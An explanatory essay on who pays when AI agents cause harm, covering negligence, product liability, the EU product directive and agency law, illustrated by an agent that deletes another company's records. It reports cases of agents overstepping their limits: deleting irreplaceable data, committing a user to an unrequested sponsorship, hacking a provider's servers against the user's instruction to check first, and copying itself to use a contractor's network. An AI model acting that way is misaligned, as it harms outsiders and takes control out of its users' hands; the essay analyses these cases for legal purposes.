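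Industry custom is an unreliable guide to reasonable care when practice changes every few months. Until August 2026, the usual practice at Anthropic, one of the largest developers, was for a coding agent to ask its user before most commands. But in the company's own study, most people let a dangerous command through, so a developer could follow the old custom and still give outsiders very little protection.

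*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's shipping cases, is the classic answer to a defence based on custom. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the New Jersey coast. With working radio receivers, the tugs' masters would have heard the weather reports and probably taken shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, although a suitable set cost little. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

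On this reasoning, every developer of cloud agents could be careless in the same way. If they all let agents delete storage permanently, a court could still ask why none had made deletions reversible, as the cloud provider Railway did after the PocketOS accident. This reasoning applies only to precautions that already exist and cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

English judges would also look at expert evidence and industry guidance. Bristows list data quality, testing, the design of guardrails, and whether anyone should have used AI for the task. Some professional bodies have begun to write such guidance, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors as an example.

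Developers' own safety policies can also serve as evidence. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish protocols against severe risks, including cyberattacks and thefts that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. If a company skipped a test described in its protocol, a claimant could point to that. Ramakrishnan suggests that voluntary safety promises to governments might even help establish a duty, since officials may have held back from regulating because of them. These documents mostly cover disasters, though, and would contain little about a courier's delivery records. A company that expects its promises to come up in court also has some reason to keep them vague.

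### Whether the failure caused the loss

The courier company must show that it would still have the records without the developer's particular failure, not just that the agent deleted them. If the failure was that nobody asked the retailer's IT manager for approval, the developer will reply that the manager would have clicked "yes", and Anthropic's study supports that reply. A 48-hour delay like Railway's might not have saved the records either, because nobody had opened the volume for months, so nobody would have noticed the deletion in time.

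The company's lawyers would do better to argue that a careful agent would move unused storage to a cheap archive instead of deleting it. If the agent had done that, the records would have survived whatever the manager clicked, and the retailer would still have saved money.

Causation is harder to prove when the developer's failure was too little testing. Ramakrishnan discusses an argument by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, that a victim must show what more testing would have revealed and that the developer would then have changed the model or held it back. Models are so opaque that this may be impossible.

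Courts have relaxed the rules in other fields where causation was this hard to prove. When a manufacturer fails to give a warning, many US courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, writing that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. English judges can read a claimant's evidence generously where the defendant failed to keep records, and in *Fairchild* (2002) they accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk of injury. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI agents raise causation problems like those in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment.

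Courts developed much of this leniency in cases about sick and injured people. English courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so a company that lost its delivery records can't count on the same leniency.

Foreseeability should be easier for the courier company to prove, because each publicised deletion makes it harder for a developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. The company's failure to keep a second copy could reduce its damages but, under English law, could not eliminate them.

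### Is negligence enough?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if US courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms are still forming. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

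An essay in Noema argues that developers are liable only if they skip a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the injury. A company that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were likely to fail. However, following standard practice is not a complete defence under *The T.J. Hooper*, though the victim still has to identify a better practice and prove that it would have prevented the injury.

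Victims may be able to prove fault without seeing inside the model. Ramakrishnan notes that courts judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and decide whether people were careless without understanding their brains. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, from which a court may reasonably infer fault. Ramakrishnan would let a jury make a similar inference whenever a model clearly malfunctions, or even require the developer to prove that it took care. Such a rule would easily cover fraud by an agent. It might not cover the cloud-bill agent, which had permission to delete and misjudged what was waste, because its developer could deny that it malfunctioned.

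Some harms would have happened even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of AI agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Weil argues that it isn't, because courts examine precautions one at a time and can't fault a developer for omitting one that current science doesn't offer.

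Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Jurors would react very badly to that defence, and California now bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

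This argument is convincing for an agent that should never have gone on sale. It doesn't help the courier company if the agent was worth releasing and its developer took every sensible precaution. In the earlier example, it was reasonable to sell the agent even though the best setting still caused harm of 1 per million tasks. Freshfields quotes the UK panel as saying of such losses that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

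### What a developer learns from all this

As Shavell's model predicts, a developer preparing for a negligence claim will favour precautions it can show to a court, such as test reports and approval prompts. Training an agent to be less confident that a file it has not opened is unneeded might prevent more mistaken deletions, but is harder to show to a court. Logs are valuable in England, where a court may hold missing records against the company that failed to keep them.

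A developer's safety tests can also be used against it. A developer that tests for wrongful deletions can present the testing as proof of care. But if it finds that the agent deletes the wrong volume once in 50,000 tasks and releases it anyway, the same test report shows that it knew of the risk. In the US, this may expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan therefore expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and considers this a strong reason to regulate before harm occurs. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that a model causes harm would become even more damaging to its developer.

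Updating an agent can create a similar difficulty. The UK panel thinks an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. On its own, this gives developers a reason to leave a dangerous agent unpatched. A&O Shearman thinks other considerations will probably outweigh it, since failing to update could itself be careless and would lead to more accidents and more claims.

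Negligence has the least influence over the activity level, or how widely developers sell their agents. Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier route. A court is just as unlikely to find a developer careless for selling a defensible agent to a million customers instead of ten thousand, even though a hundred times as many outsiders might lose their files.

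## When is an AI agent a defective product?

Product liability should help the courier company because the court would judge the product the developer sold, rather than the developer's conduct, as in a negligence case. The company knows what the agent did to its records but almost nothing about how anyone tested it. It would still have to show that the agent counts as a product and was defective, and American courts usually decide whether a design is defective by weighing costs and risks, much as Hand did.

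SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces modern product liability in the US to California Supreme Court Justice Roger Traynor. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody could prove negligence, because manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public can't and can insure against the cost. He wrote this view into California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963).

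### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, like a cracked bottle. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every copy has it. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger.

Copies of software are normally identical, so AI agents will rarely have manufacturing defects. One could arise if the developer meant to ship the cloud-bill agent with a confirmation step but a faulty release left it out for some customers. The courier company might go further and argue that if the agent deletes the wrong volume once in 50,000 tasks, that failure is a manufacturing defect, like one cracked bottle in a large batch. The developer would answer that every customer received the same software and that occasional errors are part of how it works, which makes them a matter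 of design.

The developer probably has the stronger argument, but the question matters a lot because only manufacturing defects bring fully strict liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" liability for bad designs and missing warnings has moved toward negligence, and treats the rule for manufacturing defects as a workable model for AI.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The ordinary buyer of a cloud agent is someone like the retailer's IT manager, who probably expects an agent told to cut the bill to delete some files, but not to destroy the only copy of another company's records without asking. A jury could easily find an agent with no confirmation step defective on that basis. The courier company did not buy the agent, but Florida's highest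 court, for one, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976).

The problem with this test is that an agent might eventually pass because everyone knows that it is dangerous. Buyers expect less of agents after each publicised deletion, and a developer can lower their expectations faster by calling its product experimental.

The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. California courts consider whether a safer alternative was available and feasible, and what it would have cost. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes this risk-utility test as the dominant one in the US and restates it in Hand's terms. A design is defective if it lacks a safeguard that would cost less than the expected harm it prevents. Such safeguards include content filters, human oversight and a ban on creating certain sub-agents.

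With the invented figures for the cloud-bill agent, this test gives the same result as the Hand test for negligence. An agent that acts freely is defective, but one on the middle setting, which asks before irreversible steps, is not. A developer that ships the middle setting therefore owes nothing for the harm that remains.

Those figures assume that asking for confirmation prevents three-quarters of the harm. If IT managers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking would spare outsiders about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 users lose by being asked. At the testers' later rate of 5%, it would spare outsiders only 0.2, so an agent with no confirmation step would pass the test. An automatic check that caught 89%, as Anthropic's did, would spare them about 3.6.

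The courier company's lawyers would therefore do better to propose an automatic check or an archive for unused files as the safer alternative. A developer thinking about juries may still prefer a confirmation prompt, because jurors can immediately understand the claim that the agent should have asked "Are you sure?"

Product liability still has some advantages for victims. They don't have to identify a careless decision inside the company, and they can often sue sellers as well as makers. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, the California Court of Appeal applied the doctrine to every business in a product's chain of distribution, as long as the doctrine's policies support doing so. An online store that sold other companies' agents might have to pay for their defects, which would give it a reason to be selective about which agents it sells.

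### Warnings

A developer can add a sentence about permanent deletion to its documentation at almost no cost. The warning weakens any claim by the retailer that it wasn't warned, but it doesn't help the courier company, which never sees the documentation. Under Florida law, a buyer who did not read a warning cannot claim that its wording was inadequate, and a buyer who already knew of the danger cannot claim that a warning was missing. These rules give developers a reason to add warnings even if nobody reads them.

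A developer that avoids testing because the results could be used against it can still expose itself to punitive damages. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists situations in which US courts have awarded such damages in product cases. They include failing to warn of a known danger and failing to study a product's safety properly despite knowing of an increased risk.

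### Is software a product?

American product liability law covers products, while other rules govern services. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, can count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. An AI agent is intangible but mass-produced, and customers often rent it by the month, so it is not clearly a product or a service.

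The leading AI case concerned a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide after intimate conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims.

In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including the lack of an age check and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She was also not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

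The part of the ruling about Google could matter more for agents. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app, and Conway ruled that this was enough for a claim against Google as a component maker. Many agents run on another company's model. By this reasoning, a victim could also sue that company if the model was defective or if the company had taken a substantial part in building it into a defective agent.

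A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the complaint's facts are true, so Conway never decided whether the app was defective. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, as Rinkerman notes, and no jury heard the claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether a chatbot is a product as a question that is still open.

Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product claims over an algorithm's design go forward. In *Neville v. Snap*, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat and let the case continue. Another California judge, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, dismissed the product claims because a social media platform is not tangible.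 The claimants still won in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog. If the usual test for a design defect is close to negligence, it makes sense that they could win without the product claims.

Suits against AI developers may soon clarify this question. In February 2026 a judge grouped several California cases against OpenAI under the Superior Court's heading *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though the heading doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Google argued in May that a complaint about the design of its Gemini chatbot was really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT can't be a product,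 according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Rinkerman points out that a complaint over the same shooting relies on OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product.

An agent that takes actions should be easier to class as a product than a chatbot that only produces text. Deleting a storage volume expresses no idea, and the courier company's loss did not depend on anyone believing what the agent wrote. The argument that software is a service is harder to dismiss, since a developer may run the agent on its own servers and adapt it to each customer. SCOCAblog, writing about social media, replies that services usually involve human judgment exercised for a particular customer, whereas an app's maker gives everyone the same engineered system. That seems right for a standard cloud agent, but it is less convincing for one that a consultant builds for a single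 retailer.

Even if the courier company won that argument, it would again have to persuade a court that its data was property, because US product liability generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss.

### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

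EU Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive will probably cover many older agents before long, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own continued learning.

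A company that puts its name on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that such a company is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money they lose. The supplier of the underlying model can be liable as a component maker, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the rest of the agent or from the agent maker's instructions.

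A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large is entitled to expect, and they must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The victim need not propose a better design. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council say that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

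Read literally, that comes close to true strict liability, and developers would have to pay for some of the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. A court could also read it more narrowly, because the victim still has to prove a defect.

European developers will get less protection from warnings. Under the preamble, listing every conceivable side effect of a product does not avoid liability. The preamble also treats some careless use as foreseeable, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A user who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it looks very similar. If courts accept the comparison, a developer could not rely on a prompt that it knew people would ignore. The developer would have to limit what the agent can delete, or make deletions reversible.

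### Proof and continuing responsibility

A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, for instance because it lacked legally required logs.

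Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, so it is in a much stronger position if it has tested its agent and kept good logs. A developer that never tested for wrongful deletions would have no bad results to disclose, but it would also have little evidence to offer against a victim who had shown a likely defect.

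Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Developers mostly lose this defence if they can still update the software. They remain liable for defects caused by their updates and for harm caused by the lack of an update needed for safety. They have no general duty to provide updates, and they may owe less compensation to a victim who carelessly failed to install one.

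In English negligence law, sending updates may help to show that a developer took on a duty of care, which gives developers a reason not to send them. The directive removes this incentive because a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it, so a developer cannot avoid liability by leaving a known fault unpatched. A developer could still limit its responsibility by selling a downloadable agent that it cannot update. Such an agent might well be less safe, and the developer would remain liable for any defect present at release.

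The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the developer's control. What the developer actually knew is irrelevant. This defence would be very unlikely to succeed for an agent that deletes the wrong files, because so many cases have been published. The outcome is less clear if an agent causes harm in a way that no researcher had seen before. The developer would argue that the defect was undiscoverable, and the victim would point to the passage on unexpected behaviour. European courts will have to decide whether knowing that AI models behave unpredictably is the same as being able to discover a particular defect.

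Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and for the most part they may not make it stricter or more lenient. One exception is the defence for undiscoverable defects. A state can keep an existing rule that denies this defence, or deny it for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies this and the measure is proportionate. Those categories could in principle include AI agents. National law also determines the standard of proof, how courts calculate compensation, and whether victims can recover for losses such as distress.

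### Whose losses count

The courier company cannot claim under the directive, because only human beings can. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. PocketOS could not have claimed for its booking records either. Both companies would have to rely on contracts or ordinary national law.

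Suppose instead that a woman asks an agent to free up space on her home computer, and it deletes the only copies of her family photographs. The directive covers that loss. If the retailer's IT manager had carelessly given an agent access to her photographs, the developer could not use this mistake to reduce what it owed her. But her compensation might be small. She could recover the cost of restoring the files, if anyone can restore them, but compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law. If she had kept a backup she could restore for free, she might have no financial loss to claim.

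The directive therefore puts the most pressure on developers whose agents can injure people, for example by controlling machinery, and much less on those whose agents manage company servers. A developer that sells one agent to both households and businesses may give everyone the same safe defaults, because maintaining two versions is expensive. If it keeps two, the directive gives it a reason to make deletions reversible on home computers, while safeguards in the business version would depend on other laws and customers' bargaining power.

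## When does the law treat an AI agent's act as a person's own?

If a careless technician, rather than an AI agent, had wiped the courier company's records, the retailer would have had to pay for the loss. That rule comes from agency law, which governs people acting through others. Deployers now give the same work to AI agents, so courts have to decide how much of agency law still applies.

### Authority and employment

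The Restatement (Third) of Agency describes two kinds of authority to make contracts for someone else, called the principal. A legal agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the agent has authority. Either kind binds the principal to the contract.

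DeMott describes one case in which a court rejected a claim of apparent authority and one in which a court accepted it. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an email address at Recovery Express ordered old railcars for scrap, and his cheque for about $115,757 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough, a night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), Edison's company told its agent to promise singers payment only out of the revenue from their recitals. The agent hired them on the usual unconditional terms, and the company had to honour those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an odd restriction. A limit that outsiders can't see therefore does little to protect the principal from their claims.

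For torts, an employer's liability depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. If a van driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery round, the employer is liable however well it trained the driver. The employer is not liable if the driver had taken the van to visit a friend two towns away, which lawyers call a "frolic". The Restatement, as excerpted in Open Casebook, puts a frolic outside the scope of employment because the employee doesn't intend it to serve any purpose of the employer.

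Disobeying instructions does not by itself put an employee on a "frolic", outside the scope of the job. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had given its drivers printed instructions not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver was doing its work, however badly.

### Why software falls outside the employment rule

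DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, maintains that a program is only its user's tool. If so, the user can't escape responsibility for a malfunction by arguing that the program was on a "frolic", as an employer might argue when an employee goes off on personal business.

This tool theory is strict on users who make contracts through software, but much less so on those whose software harms a stranger. If a van's brakes fail, the owner isn't automatically liable. The victim has to show that the owner neglected the brakes, or that some other rule makes the owner liable. Similarly, the courier company can't win just by showing that the retailer's tool deleted its records.

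Mishcon de Reya explain that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also ruled out vicarious liability for AI systems because one person can be vicariously liable only for the act of another legal person that is itself liable. The retailer would still have to pay if its IT manager carelessly gave the agent a login that allowed deletion, because the manager is an employee.

This gives businesses a financial reason to replace people with software. Suppose that a technician carelessly wipes someone else's data once in 10,000 jobs, an AI agent does so once in 5,000, and each loss costs the victim $50,000. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is $5 per job with the technician and $10 with the agent. The retailer pays the $5, but it pays nothing for the harm the agent does if it chose and configured the agent with reasonable care. If the two otherwise cost the same, the retailer saves $5 per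 job by switching to the agent, even though the agent does twice the harm.

English law closes this gap where a duty is "non-delegable", which means that whoever owes it remains liable even after handing the work to someone else. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the panel's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from it afterwards. Such duties are rare, and arise in places like prisons, care homes and schools. The retailer almost certainly owed no such duty to the courier company.

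### Contracts that no human read

Legislators addressed automated contracts long before current AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that 49 US states have adopted it and that New York has its own statute. Connecticut's version, quoted in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024), allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The official commentary describes the program as a tool of the person using it.

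A person therefore can't escape a contract merely because software made it. It is less clear whether the user is bound when the software goes far beyond its instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

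No court ruled on the sponsorship. Under the tool theory, the acceptance would count as if Heyneman had typed it himself. A human assistant would have lacked actual authority for such a deal, and apparent authority would have depended on what Heyneman had led the organisers to believe. Rasmusen (2004) suggests deciding such cases by asking who could have avoided the unwanted contract with the least effort or expense, as economists do for accidents. For a routine purchase, that is usually the user, who can set a spending limit. But if the organisers knew that they were negotiating with software in the middle of the night, they could easily have waited for Heyneman to confirm.

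In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. According to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, the exchange could undo the trades only if the trader using the program had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the trader's programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and let the trades stand. The dissenting view was that any reasonable trader would have recognised an error.

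The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. But an AI agent may do things that its programmer never considered, so a court can learn very little from what the programmer knew. As the paper points out, this approach might also let companies disclaim responsibility by arguing that the agent behaved unexpectedly.

### A chatbot's promise and a rejected job applicant

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on who is legally responsible for an AI system's statements. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears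 small claims.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The member also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

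The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal found Air Canada itself at fault for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence, and didn't hold that a chatbot is a legal agent. The UK panel takes a similar view of companies that present a chatbot as speaking for them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise such companies to tell customers that the chatbot's output may be wrong and doesn't represent the company's views. This warning is an easy way for a company to protect itself, but it doesn't make the answers any better, and Moffatt won even though the correct policy was one click away.

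In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. US discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday as an agent because employers had allegedly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. She distinguished software that simply applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. In 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither of these early rulings found that Workday had discriminated.

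The theory lets victims sue a vendor directly instead of relying on its customers to complain. However, it rests on the wording of discrimination law, so it wouldn't help the courier company. The theory also gives vendors a reason to leave the final decision to their customers, for example by ranking applicants instead of rejecting any. This might improve decisions if recruiters looked carefully at the lower-ranked applicants. But if recruiters discarded the bottom half of the list, the change would lower the vendor's legal risk without helping applicants.

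### Barring the autonomy defence

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants have already invoked the section against OpenAI.

The retailer couldn't argue that it owes nothing because the agent chose to delete the records on its own, but the courier company would still have to prove every part of its negligence claim. Defendants can also present evidence on causation and foreseeability under the section, and can blame other people. The retailer could therefore argue that it had configured the agent carefully, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer was at fault. Yao notes that the legislation leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

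The barred argument may be hard to distinguish from the permitted one, because "the agent did this by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this" will often describe the same event. Defendants will presumably use the second, and California courts will have to decide when it merely rewords the barred argument.

### Where lawyers in Singapore disagreed

Singapore's paper records discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. They looked briefly at agency law, then concentrated on contract and negligence. Most thought that existing law could handle many cases, though victims would find it slow and expensive to prove their claims.

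In a hypothetical test case, Alice asks a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud provider that stores it is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to check with her before any high-impact action. The agent reasons that she is asleep and the class will fill up, so it hacks the provider's servers. The hack causes more downtime and exposes the data of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft.

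A human assistant who did this would have broken Alice's instructions, but would have been trying to do the job she assigned. Under the Restatement's test, the act would probably fall within the scope of employment, so Alice would have to pay. With an AI agent, she probably owes nothing if she took as much care as what the group called a "reasonable non-technical user" would. The agent's supplier has a disclaimer and may not owe strangers a duty of care. The group accepted that everyone involved might have been careful and the victims might get nothing.

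Its members disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Some pointed out that under the law only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it comes about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that the agent will lose people money, even if nobody imagines that it will steal from their accounts. Others went further, arguing that since everyone knows agents are unpredictable, anyone who supplies or uses one accepts the risk. That would make almost any harm foreseeable, and the paper concludes that foreseeability would remain a problem unless the type of harm is defined.

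Members were similarly divided over model developers. Some expected developers only to guard against general risks, because developers can't anticipate every use. Others thought developers had the most control over how agents behave and so should do more.

Some members worried that strict liability would discourage testing by treating developers who invest in it the same as those who don't. In Shavell's model, however, testing saves a strictly liable developer money whenever it prevents enough accidents, so this worry seems mostly misplaced. The same members also worried that damages could grow without limit, since one hack by Alice's agent could harm thousands of people. That concern is harder to answer. The group discussed capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses.

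### Judging the act or judging the design

Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. Since AI agents lack human intentions, Ayres and Balkin want courts to apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do and ignore what anyone was thinking. The law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind so that fear of liability doesn't stop people from speaking or acting freely, but they argue that a program has no such freedom to protect.

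Liability can still deter the model's developer. A company that was liable whenever its model wrote something false about a politician might block all answers about politicians, including accurate ones.

The principle also leaves courts a choice that greatly affects the courier company. A court could ask whether a careful technician would have deleted the records, and make the retailer pay if not. That would come close to vicarious liability and would end the discount. Or it could ask whether the developer designed the agent with reasonable care and the retailer used it with reasonable care, which would return the courier company to an ordinary negligence claim. Ayres and Balkin seem to favour the second approach, at least for defamation, where they compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist.

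Yao proposes sorting harms by how the user and the AI system worked together. If the user controls each step, Yao would treat the system as a tool and apply ordinary product law. In joint planning, the user might set the goal while the agent chooses the means. Or the agent might advise while the user acts, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Here Yao borrows from the law on contractors and professional advisers. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goals or takes new steps without checking with anyone. Yao compares this to a frolic and would also apply strict product liability.

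The comparison with a frolic conflicts with DeMott's view that a malfunctioning program can't be on one. It is also imprecise, because a driver on a frolic pursues his own purpose, while the cloud-bill agent deleted the records to carry out its assigned task of cutting the bill. Yao would ask whether permanent deletion was part of the plan that the retailer shared with the agent, or a route that the agent chose and never presented for approval. That question is a sensible way to divide the loss between the retailer and the developer, but the main evidence would be the log of the retailer's interaction with the agent, which the courier company doesn't have.

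Yao's standard for developers includes checking the user's constraints, confirming steps as the agent works and keeping detailed logs. A developer could try to avoid findings of drift by having its agent present every step for approval. The logs would then show a shared plan, even if the user had stopped reading the prompts.

### Making the AI agent pay

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that holding people liable will not be enough, because agents will make countless decisions that no human reviews. They imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

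They describe two problems. The first, "thin" identity, is linking each action to a human who can answer for it. The second, "thick" identity, is separating AI agents into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They propose solving both with the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and could act only by using a secure digital certificate. Its AI managers would need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would take care to avoid paying damages. A-corps that let misbehaving agents spend their resources would eventually go bankrupt.

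The case for thin identity is strong even for current agents, because a victim can't sue anyone without knowing whose agent did the damage. Thick identity depends on AI systems planning far enough ahead to protect their assets. The retailer's cloud agent owns nothing and may stop running when its task ends. An A-corp with little money would also be a poor source of compensation, unless courts could make its owners pay.

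Critics doubt that AI systems need legal status. Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp run by AI agents would have human owners but no such officeholders. Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an AI agent's conduct to people serves the practical purpose of granting it personhood.

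### Who feels the pressure

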